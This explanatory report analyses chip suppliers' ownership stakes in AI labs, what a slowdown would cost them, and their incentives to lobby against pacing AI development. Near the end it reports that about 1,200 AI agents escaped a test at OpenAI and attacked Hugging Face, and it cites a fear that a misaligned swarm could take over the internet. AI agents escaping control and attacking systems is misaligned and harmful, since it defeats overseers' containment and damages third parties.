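# Chip suppliers' financial stakes in AI labs and their incentives against slowing AI development

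## Which chip suppliers own part of which AI labs?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX. They use specialised chips from a few suppliers, of which Nvidia is by far the largest. AMD and Broadcom also sell AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own and rent them out through their cloud businesses. Since 2023 these suppliers have been buying shares in the labs. By November 2026 Amazon and Google together owned 28% of Anthropic, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI.

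Suppose a lab or a government proposes slowing the lab's work because new models are arriving faster than anyone can check that they are safe, and legislators ask the lab's chip supplier for its opinion. The supplier earns money whenever the lab buys more chips. It also owns part of the lab, and may have lent it money or promised to cover some of its debts. Whether these ties lead suppliers to organise against a slowdown, and whether they leave labs less free to slow down, depends first on who owns how much of whom and what rights the shares carry.

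### Four ways to slow down

A *pause* stops some or all training or release of new models, while *pacing* means that developers deliberately slow the rate at which frontier models improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in an essay of 12 September 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his central claim that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time to advance alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he repeated the promise on the company's behalf, saying that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer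 who follows the AI industry closely, interprets the promise as conditional in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In his reading, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

Governments can also impose restraint through rules about chips. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a lab may still train a model but takes on legal duties, such as testing the model or reporting it to a regulator. Regulators count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

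*Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced chips to named countries, here mainly United States limits on sales to China. An American lab can train as fast as before under these controls, so a supplier could oppose them for reasons unrelated to the labs it part-owns. Nvidia's latest revenue forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

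### Sales, shares and credit

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Each step takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which AI chips do quickly because they carry out many calculations at once. Labs also need chips to respond to users after training and to run the many experiments behind each model they release.

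Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to* (2026). Although Anthropic's income is growing fast, this was its biggest expense and equaled about 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue for those months. Anthropic divides its chip purchases among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD.

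Chip suppliers and AI labs have three kinds of financial tie. The oldest is sales, in which the lab buys chips or rents time on them. Another is shares, which give the supplier part of the lab's value. The third is credit, which covers loans, permission to pay later, and guarantees that the supplier will pay the lab's lenders or landlords if the lab does not. A supplier and a lab can have all three ties at once, and some instruments combine two of them. Amazon and Google bought much of their holding in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, and a supplier can release it in steps as the customer takes delivery of chips.

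Amazon and Google also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, up from 11% in 2023, according to the company's final prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public), as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. The two suppliers profit when Anthropic rents their chips, when it sells Claude through them and when its share price rises. They also compete with it, Google with its Gemini models and Amazon with Nova.

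### The size of each stake

After Anthropic's offering, Amazon held 1.94 billion of its 13.22 billion outstanding shares, or 14.6%, and Google held 1.77 billion, or 13.4%. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives these counts from the final prospectus. Counting shares is the most reliable way to work out a percentage, and it is possible for Anthropic because the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

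OpenAI is not publicly listed, so the estimate of Nvidia's stake is cruder. It divides Nvidia's investment by the valuation that investors agreed for the funding round. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026. Martin Cid Magazine gives the valuation for OpenAI's fundraising early that year as $852 billion. The resulting stake is 3.5%, assuming the valuation includes the new money, as headline figures usually do. Any later sale of new shares would reduce that percentage.

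Nvidia's stake in SpaceX comes to about 1.2%, but this estimate is even rougher because it combines prices from different days. Dina puts the value of Nvidia's holding at $21 billion on 30 June 2026. SpaceX as a whole was worth about $1.77 trillion at the price of its share offering that month, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX shares opened 11% above the offer price, and at that level the same $21 billion would be 1.1%.

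| Owner | Owns part of | Date | Money put in | Approximate share | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (supplier) | Anthropic (lab) | 2023 to 2026 | About $18 billion | 14.6% | 1.94 billion of 13.22 billion shares |
| Google (supplier) | Anthropic (lab) | 2023 to November 2026 | About $33 billion | 13.4% | 1.77 billion of 13.22 billion shares |
| Nvidia (supplier) | OpenAI (lab) | February 2026 | $30 billion | 3.5% | $30 billion ÷ $852 billion |
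| Nvidia (supplier) | SpaceX, including xAI (lab) | Held on 30 June 2026 | Worth $21 billion; cost unclear | 1.1% to 1.2% | $21 billion ÷ $1.77 trillion or a little more |
| Nvidia (supplier) | Anthropic (lab) | November 2026; "up to $10 billion" announced November 2025 | $10 billion | At least 0.9% | 120.5 million of 13.22 billion shares |
| AMD (supplier) | Anthropic (lab) | November 2026 | $2.5 billion | 0.2% | 30.1 million of 13.22 billion shares |
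| Broadcom (supplier) | Anthropic (lab) | November 2026 | $1 billion | 0.1% | 12.0 million of 13.22 billion shares |
| Nvidia (supplier) | Mistral and smaller labs | Various | Unclear | Unclear | No reliable figures for either part of the sum |
| OpenAI (lab) | AMD (supplier) | Warrant of October 2025 | One cent a share | Up to about 10%, if OpenAI earns all of it | Up to 160 million of about 1.6 billion shares |

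The percentages in the table are not proportional to the money invested because the suppliers paid different prices per share. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon's convertible notes, with a face value of $6.2 billion, convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Nvidia paid $83 a share in November 2026, so its $10 billion bought less than 1% of Anthropic. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion between them, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the price Nvidia paid.

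Amazon's economic interest is also larger than its 14.6% stake. An ownership cap limits how many notes it can convert at one time, and Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the listing. According to the prospectus, Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted all its notes. However, all the Anthropic percentages would be lower if they counted every share Anthropic may have to issue, for example to employees. That would raise the total to 18.14 billion shares and reduce Google's stake to 9.8% and Nvidia's to 0.7%.

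Nvidia has backed several smaller developers, including the French lab Mistral. These stakes are private, and Dina says outsiders cannot examine Nvidia's private holdings the way they can its public ones.

Unlike the other deals in the table, the AMD warrant lets a lab acquire a stake in its supplier. Under the agreement AMD announced in October 2025, OpenAI can acquire AMD shares almost free, in steps that depend on how many AMD chips it deploys and on AMD's share price. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to keep buying chips. AMD's July 2026 agreement to supply hardware to Anthropic was more typical. It included a commitment by AMD to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, of which AMD bought $2.5 billion in November.

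### What Nvidia owns

Nvidia has invested more widely than any other supplier. Its equity investments rose from $2.2 billion in July 2024 to $7 billion in July 2025 and $99 billion on 26 July 2026, according to the quarterly filing that Dina cites for the last figure. On 25 October 2026, Nvidia held $44.2 billion in marketable shares and $65.5 billion in holdings it cannot readily sell, mostly in private companies, according to Asianet Newsable. These two categories total $109.7 billion, up from about $96 billion in July. The July total of $99 billion also included $3 billion in companies over which Nvidia has more influence.

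The $99 billion includes Nvidia's holdings in companies that are not AI labs. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that the company had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, including $30 billion into OpenAI, which leaves a little under $20 billion for the others. Her figure is the amount invested, while the $99 billion is current value, so dividing one by the other would not give the labs' share. The largest disclosed holding in a listed company was Intel, the American chipmaker, where a $5 billion investment had grown to $30 billion by 30 June. Nvidia also held between $2 billion and $5 billion each in CoreWeave, which buys its chips and rents out access to them, and in Coherent, Synopsys and Nokia. A good part of the growth in the total since July 2025 therefore came from Intel's share price, which has little to do with whether a lab trains its next model on time.

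These values also fluctuate. Nvidia's Intel and SpaceX shares were together worth $51 billion on 30 June, more than the $48 billion it reported for all its marketable holdings four weeks later. Either share prices fell in July or Nvidia counts some of the stock under another heading. Its private holdings grew from about $48 billion to $65.5 billion between July and October, but the published totals do not show how much of the increase came from new investment and how much from Nvidia raising the value of stakes it already held.

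Nvidia's leadership said in the spring that the buying of labs was nearly over. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, told a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026 that the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic were probably the last, because both labs were about to list. Jacobs, in *Nvidia says its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are likely its last*, took this for a retreat and noted that some observers doubted Huang's explanation, since investors often buy into private companies right up to a listing. Nvidia had by then settled on $30 billion for OpenAI, after floating a sum of up to $100 billion the previous September. (Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026).)

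By the autumn Nvidia was buying again. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic was in talks to make Nvidia an anchor investor, which commits to buying a fixed amount of shares before an offering, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* On 10 November Anthropic confirmed that Nvidia would buy $10 billion of its shares. Google would also buy $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron $1 billion each. An arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would buy $500 million. The seven bought at the public offering price in a private sale alongside the offering, according to the filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

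Nvidia may not have gone back on Huang's word. Its quarterly report for the period to October 2025 listed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, subject to conditions. Cape Fear Advisors believes the November 2026 purchase fulfilled that agreement, but says this is its own inference. If so, Nvidia made no new commitment after March. If not, Nvidia may also hold earlier shares in Anthropic, which would make the 0.9% in the table too low. The prospectus does not settle the question because, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) explains, Anthropic had to name only its large shareholders, which are Amazon and Google. The wording in the press does not help much either, as Nolan (2026), writing in June, referred to $10 billion that Nvidia had "committed".

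### Votes and board seats

Chip suppliers hold large stakes in SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year. Anthropic therefore provides the most detailed public account of a supplier's rights in a lab.

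Those rights are limited. Amazon's and Google's shares, and those from the private sale, are all Class N, which has the same economic value as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as mainly the company's strategic business partners. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert into ordinary shares with one vote each, so the buyer gets voting power that the partner did not have.

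Amazon, Google and Nvidia hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which give them no say in choosing directors. Any vote they had on general matters would count for little, because the seven co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of those votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

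OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so it remains unclear whether Nvidia's $30 billion investment came with votes, a board seat or neither. A holding of about 1% in SpaceX is too small to determine the company's decisions.

A supplier without voting rights can still sell its shares, and once it has sold them, they no longer give it a reason to care how fast the lab moves. Existing Anthropic shareholders with more than 0.5% face limits on selling for up to 365 days, The Tech Portal reports. Amazon and Google are both above that threshold. Shares from the private sale come with no agreement limiting their resale, according to Cape Fear Advisors, although securities law still restricts it. Nvidia may therefore be free to sell sooner than Amazon or Google.

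Suppliers also have influence that does not depend on votes. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and it calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It says the cloud companies might put their own need for chips, or that of rival labs they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared. Anthropic does not mention in these warnings the risk of a shareholder pressing it to build faster.

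## How would a slowdown cost a chip supplier money?

Whether a supplier has reason to press a lab to keep building depends on how much it would lose if the lab slowed. It can lose money through each of its three ties to a lab. It sells fewer chips, its shares fall in value, and it may have to pay debts that the lab cannot. A rough estimate adds the three losses together:

Loss = (gross margin × yearly sales × fraction of sales lost × years) + (stake × write-down) + (guarantees × rise in default probability × share not recovered)

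Gross margin is the share of sales revenue left after the cost of making the product. Nvidia's was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, so losing a $100 sale costs it about $75, because it saves the $25 it would have spent on manufacturing. Salaries and research costs continue during a slowdown, so the formula uses gross margin instead of final profit. The other sales figures in the formula are the supplier's annual sales, the fraction lost, and the number of years the loss lasts.

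A supplier's stake is the value of its shares in AI labs, and a write-down is a cut in that value. The cut can take time to appear in the accounts. In its report for the quarter ending in July, Nvidia (2026) says it records private holdings at cost and changes the figure when it sees similar shares sell at a different price or judges that a holding has lost value.

The last part of the formula follows how banks estimate credit losses. A guarantee costs the supplier money only if the lab defaults (fails to pay what it owes). The expected cost of a slowdown is therefore the sum guaranteed, times the increase in the chance of default, times the share of that sum the supplier could not recover by, for example, finding another tenant for the data centre.

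### A worked example for Nvidia

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October, or about $430 billion a year at the same pace. If a slowdown removed 10% of those sales for one year, Nvidia would lose about $43 billion of revenue and $32 billion of gross profit. It has also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, and a 30% write-down of those shares would cost it about another $15 billion. Its guarantees total at most $118 billion, mostly for a data-centre campus that OpenAI will rent. If the chance of default on the full amount rose by five percentage points, and Nvidia recovered half of what it paid out, its expected cost would rise by about $3 billion.

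The 10%, the 30%, the five points and the half are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow and change. The 74.8% margin covers the whole company, but data-centre products make up about 93% of sales, so the margin on them cannot be very different. All amounts are before tax.

| Case | Lost sales | Lab shares | Guarantees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of data-centre sales lost for a year | $32 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $50 billion |
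| The same, but 70% of the lost sales arrive later | $10 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $28 billion |
| The same as the first case, but Nvidia cannot cancel its own orders for parts | $43 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $61 billion |
| 10% of sales lost for three years | $97 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $115 billion |
| Labs slow down but chip sales do not change | $0 | $15 billion | $3 billion | $18 billion |

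In the first case, lost sales account for nearly two-thirds of the loss. The loss on shares is larger only when Nvidia permanently loses less than about 4.7% of a year's data-centre sales, or roughly 17 days' worth. The shares still matter, because gains on equity holdings made up $23.7 billion of the $141.4 billion that Nvidia earned before tax in the six months to July, though some of those gains came from companies that are not labs.

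The guarantees are the smallest item, and a slowdown in 2027 would probably not make them cost Nvidia anything immediately. The guarantees for the OpenAI campus take effect building by building from fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, and Nvidia has paid nothing on any guarantee so far, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). The sales that depend on the campus are worth much more than $3 billion. Nvidia estimates in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* that each generation of chips it installs there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. If a slowdown led OpenAI to give up the site, most of Nvidia's loss would therefore be in sales.

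The formula also leaves out some exposures. Nvidia has agreed to pay smaller cloud companies for computing capacity that they cannot rent to anyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts these agreements at $32 billion. If a slowdown left a fifth of that capacity without other customers, Nvidia would owe about $6 billion, twice the figure for guarantees. In July, customers also owed Nvidia $63 billion for products it had already delivered.

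Adding up the parts separately also makes them look more independent than they are. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, owns part of it and guarantees the campus it will rent. If OpenAI got into trouble, Nvidia could lose money on all three at once.

Unlike Nvidia, Amazon and Google could plausibly have more at stake in their Anthropic shares than in chip sales to the company. A 30% fall in their $308 billion of Anthropic shares would cost them $92 billion between them. Anthropic's compute spending ran at about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to Amazon and Google and then stopped, they would have lost only a fifth as much in a year's revenue as on their shares. This gap will narrow because Anthropic's compute spending is growing fast.

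### Sales that come late

After a temporary pause, labs will buy some of the chips they would have bought during it. If 70% of the lost sales are only deferred, Nvidia permanently loses 30% of $32 billion in gross profit, or about $10 billion. Receiving the other $22.5 billion a year late costs it about $2 billion more, at a discount rate of 10% a year.

On these numbers, Nvidia would lose more on its shares, $15 billion, than on sales. But that loss assumes a 30% write-down, which is more than a delay alone would cause. If a pause delayed all of a lab's future profits by a year and changed nothing else, the lab would be worth about 9% less at the same discount rate, and Nvidia's $50 billion of shares would lose about $4.5 billion in value. The shares would fall by 30% only if investors also came to doubt the lab's prospects, for instance because rivals that kept going had caught up.

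A delayed stock market listing, such as OpenAI's, can hurt a shareholder even when the business is sound. According to *Tech-Aktien stürzen ab* (2026), a German market report on the September sell-off, delayed offerings or slower expansion would reduce the gains Nvidia could expect from its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia might lose no sales if other customers took the chips. Kress told analysts in November that demand still exceeded supply, so a lab that cancelled an order would free up chips for the next buyer in the queue. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that she had called Nvidia's products "fungible and durable", meaning that another customer could use them if a partner changed its plans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, expects the shortage of compute to last "no matter what". As long as they are right, a slowdown by one or two labs would mostly change who receives Nvidia's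 chips. Nvidia would lose sales if many buyers slowed down, or if a slowdown lasted long enough to clear the queue.

### Parts that Nvidia has already ordered

Nvidia designs chips but relies on other companies to make them and supply the memory, and it must order far ahead. The lost-sales figure of $32 billion applies if Nvidia can cancel its own orders when a customer cancels, saving the manufacturing cost. If it has to pay for the parts anyway and cannot use them elsewhere, the loss rises towards the full $43 billion of revenue.

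Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that $69 billion of the October total is scheduled for the period to the end of January 2027, $203 billion for fiscal 2028 (the year to January 2028), $92 billion for fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that. In July, the amount for fiscal 2028 was $87 billion. Nvidia attributes most of the latest increase to multi-year purchases of memory.

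Nvidia's $203 billion in purchase commitments seems to be about as much as it would spend to make everything it expects to sell in fiscal 2028. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, if the last quarter comes in at the forecast $130 billion. Nvidia expects growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring sales to about $741 billion, and a gross margin of 72% to 73%. Making those products would then cost between $200 billion and $208 billion. The match is approximate, since some of the parts will go into products sold later and manufacturing costs include more than these purchases. Still, it suggests that a sudden drop in sales would leave Nvidia with a lot of unused parts.

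The forecast also means the worked example understates what Nvidia has at stake next year, because the example uses the October pace of sales. A tenth of $741 billion is $74 billion of revenue, or about $54 billion of gross profit at the expected margin.

According to its July report, Nvidia can in certain instances cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders, though changes may cost extra. It might also be able to sell its memory, which many other companies can use, or keep it for later chips. The true figure for the worked example therefore lies between $32 billion and $43 billion.

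A government rule has already left Nvidia with goods it could not sell. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia sold mainly in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess stock and purchase obligations, and reversed only $180 million of H20 charges in the next. The H20 is closer to the worst case for a slowdown than to the typical one, because export controls can cut off a market overnight, while labs that pace their work could give suppliers notice.

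### How much chip demand depends on training

A pause in training removes only part of a lab's need for chips, and labs are only some of Nvidia's customers. Kress said in August that AI labs would contribute about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. If only the labs slowed down, they would have to cut their purchases by more than a third, with nobody else buying those chips, to reduce Nvidia's data-centre sales by 10%. The 10% loss in the worked example would therefore be a severe assumption in that case.

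The effect of a pause also depends on how labs divide their compute between research, training and answering users' requests (inference). The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research and development spending paid for experiments, unreleased models and other preparatory work, and the rest paid for the final training runs of released models. The share going to inference may have risen since 2024, as the labs' revenue has grown greatly.

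The loss would depend heavily on what the labs stopped. If the 2024 split held for all the labs, and final training runs took an assumed fifth of research and development compute, a pause in only those runs would affect about 3.6% of Nvidia's business, worth around $12 billion a year in gross profit. With the same split, stopping all research and development would affect about 18%, or more than $60 billion. If labs paused only model releases and kept training, chip purchases might not fall at all in the short run.

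Even these numbers hold only if labs buy fewer chips when they pause training. A lab can instead use its training chips to serve more users or test its existing models, and it would buy fewer new ones only once it had more than it needed for that work. But people use AI more each year in large part because models improve, so a long pause could also slow the growth in demand for inference.

Nvidia has more to lose from a shift towards inference than the chip industry as a whole does. Jay Goldberg, the only Wall Street analyst who advises selling Nvidia's shares, told Axios (*Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals*) that Nvidia owns the market for training but "does not have a lock" on inference, where dozens of competing chips are available. OpenAI still trains on Nvidia's chips but has released its own chip for answering queries. A pause that moved spending from training to inference could therefore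 help AMD, Broadcom or Google at Nvidia's expense, so chip suppliers might disagree about it.

Nvidia's revenue rose 20% in the quarter to October while OpenAI paused some of its training, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a longer pause. OpenAI is one customer, its pauses were short, and Nvidia was filling earlier orders. Demand exceeded supply, so Nvidia could have sold any chips that OpenAI turned down. Nvidia also launched its Vera Rubin platform that quarter, which brought in nearly $20 billion, about as much as the whole increase in revenue. Nvidia's growth forecast for next year is better evidence of what it expects, and it raised that forecast from about 70% to 75% in November, after the industry's calls to slow down. Nvidia has reasons to sound optimistic to investors, but it had also just committed $111 billion more to its suppliers, which it probably would not have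 done if it had expected a long slowdown.

### What share prices did in September 2026

Amodei's call for pacing came out on a Saturday, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. When markets reopened on Monday 14 September, Nvidia closed 3.36% lower, losing $176.6 billion of market value, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. AMD fell 4.4%, Broadcom 4.8% and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, 7.3%. The Nasdaq index lost only 0.6%.

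Large chip buyers did better. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her a slowdown would hurt sellers more than buyers. He said the big cloud companies have to keep building data centres while AI improves fast, but if progress slows they can stop and collect the income from what they already own, which raises their cash flow. He compared this to Amazon building fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which also increased its cash flow.

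Alphabet's shares rose even though Google owned a large part of Anthropic, one of the two labs whose leaders were talking about slowing down. If investors had mainly feared that lab shares would lose value, Alphabet's shares should have fallen. Investors seem to have been thinking more about spending on chips and buildings, and perhaps about Google's chance to gain on its rivals.

The fall in chip shares had other possible causes. Roytburg lists oil above $108 a barrel, a 10-year US government bond yield of 5%, and growing expectations that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Nvidia's shares were also already falling. 郑 reports a total fall of 8.3% over the five trading days after 4 September, which must include Monday 14 September, so the shares had lost about 5% before Amodei's essay could affect them, although warnings about safety were circulating by then, including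 from an Anthropic researcher who had resigned. Nvidia had gained $441.5 billion of market value on 27 August after forecasting 70% growth. That gain was two and a half times what it lost on 14 September.

The $176.6 billion is also more than three times the $50 billion in the worked example. Investors may have expected a longer or deeper slowdown than the example assumes, since a share price reflects profits many years ahead, or they may have been reacting to the oil price and interest rates. One day's trading is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was happening, because no lab had announced a moratorium on training.

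### Reasons a supplier might want labs to go slower

Fast AI development can also cost suppliers money. A serious AI accident could lead governments to impose much harsher limits than any slowdown labs chose themselves, and public anger could delay data centres. If an accident led to rules that halved Nvidia's data-centre sales for two years, Nvidia would lose about $322 billion in gross profit at the October pace. A slowdown costing $50 billion would be worth it for Nvidia if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than about 16 percentage points. If the slowdown cost only $28 billion because most of the lost sales were deferred, nine points would be enough.

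Those are large reductions, and the slowdown would never look profitable to someone who thinks the risk of such an accident is below 9%. Some accidents might even increase sales. Huang said in September that cybersecurity would probably be AI's next major use, since companies need more AI tools to defend themselves as attacks get faster. That argument works for frequent attacks of moderate size, but much less well for a disaster that made governments switch off data centres.

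A supplier could also lose money from overbuilding. Axios points out that if Nvidia helps finance more capacity than customers can use, it could face lower chip prices, slower orders, and losses on its guarantees and investments. A slowdown might spare it some of that.

Another argument comes from research on *common ownership*, where the same investors own shares in competing companies. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in a 2018 paper that US airline ticket prices were 3% to 7% higher on the average route than they would have been under separate ownership. An airline that cuts its fares takes passengers from its rivals, so an investor who owns shares in all of them gains on one holding what it loses on the others. That investor benefits if none of them cuts fares.

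Economists usually express this as the weight that company *j* places on the profits of its rival *k*:

weight = Σ (control of *j* × ownership of *k*) ÷ Σ (control of *j* × ownership of *j*)

Each sum runs over all the investors in company *j*. If the investors who control it own none of its rival, the weight is zero and the two companies compete fully. If each of them owns equal fractions of both, the weight is one and the companies should behave as if they had merged. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the airline result in 2022, reporting that the link with prices came from airlines' market shares and not from who owned or controlled them.

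This idea suggests that an investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI should want them to race less. If each lab spends an extra $10 billion on training just to keep up with the others, none of them gains users and their shared owner is poorer. Nvidia owns shares in all three, but its Anthropic shares do not let it choose directors, so its control there is close to zero and it adds almost nothing to either sum. Under the formula, Anthropic's managers therefore have hardly any reason to consider what Nvidia wants.

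Nvidia also has a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, because it sells the chips. Suppose OpenAI spends an extra dollar on Nvidia's products, its rivals match it, and the money is entirely wasted. Nvidia loses 3.5 cents through its stake of about 3.5% in OpenAI but earns about 75 cents in gross profit on the sale. If half the dollar went on buildings and electricity instead, Nvidia would still earn about 37 cents. Nvidia would therefore gain from less racing only if it owned more than about 75% of a lab, or 37% if half the lab's spending went elsewhere. Amazon is closer to the point where it would gain, since its economic interest in Anthropic is 23.6%, counting its unconverted notes. It could prefer restraint by all the labs if it kept less than about 24 cents of each dollar Anthropic spent on its cloud.

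Nvidia also has reason to want many labs competing. The data firm PitchBook concludes in research seen by Axios that Nvidia does not care which model company wins as long as they all buy its processors. Huang welcomed the growing competition when Nvidia (2026) announced its August results. He said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout" and that now there were "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel". Several labs training similar models buy more chips than one lab would, and each has less power to bargain over prices.

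### Why a concentrated loss leads to lobbying

People with an interest in preventing something may not organise against it. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A policy that helps a group helps all its members, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each is tempted to let others do the work. Large groups whose members each have a little at stake therefore tend to stay unorganised. Small groups do better, especially if one member has so much at stake that acting alone is worthwhile. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

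George Stigler extended the argument to government rules in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Companies know what a rule will cost them and can pay lawyers, donate to campaigns and supply experts. Each voter gains or loses only a small amount, so voters have little reason to learn the details. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit.

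Chip suppliers fit Olson's description of a privileged group well. If a slowdown would cost Nvidia $50 billion, then lobbying that made it one percentage point less likely would be worth $500 million to Nvidia alone, whether or not AMD or Broadcom contributed. Spread across everyone on Earth, $50 billion is about $6 each. If a slowdown prevented a disaster, its benefits could be far greater than its costs, but they would be uncertain and almost everyone would share them, so on Olson's reasoning few people would organise to obtain them.

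The theory does not depend on suppliers owning shares in AI labs. Without any such stakes, Nvidia would still lose about $35 billion in the first case of the table and would have most of the same reasons to lobby against a slowdown. The stakes increase the potential loss, perhaps greatly for Amazon and Google.

The theory also does not predict how a company will lobby when its interests conflict. Nvidia might oppose a binding limit on training but support safety tests that reassured the public and kept data centres open. Stigler's argument allows for companies that welcome rules that burden their competitors more. A supplier might favour a pause if it expected spending to move from training to inference and thought this would give it an advantage over Nvidia. The theory does little to explain executives who act on their belief that AI is or isn't dangerous, even when this hurts the company.

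How much a company stands to lose is also an unreliable guide to whether it wins. The United States passed strict car-safety and air-pollution laws in 1966 and 1970 over the objections of large companies that stood to lose a lot, because the laws would benefit nearly everyone. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that such laws pass when someone, often a campaigner or legislator, mobilises the public, usually around a scandal or crisis.

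## Have chip suppliers opposed pauses in AI development?

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, objected to AI labs agreeing to slow down together and to new laws requiring them to. He did not oppose every pause, and said a lab that has lost control of its work should stop. Google, which also supplies AI chips and owns far more of Anthropic than Nvidia does, leaned toward a slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call for one.

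### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development now. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand the results. Second, in an accident in July, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

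Amodei proposed that labs keep training models rather than halt, but take long enough to make each one safe and have outsiders check that they had. His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each lab with the same access as an employee. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and then their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wrote that a pause "made little sense" when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

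Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Evaluators would make little difference to a chip supplier, but limits agreed between labs could have a large effect because they might cover the amount of computation used for training.

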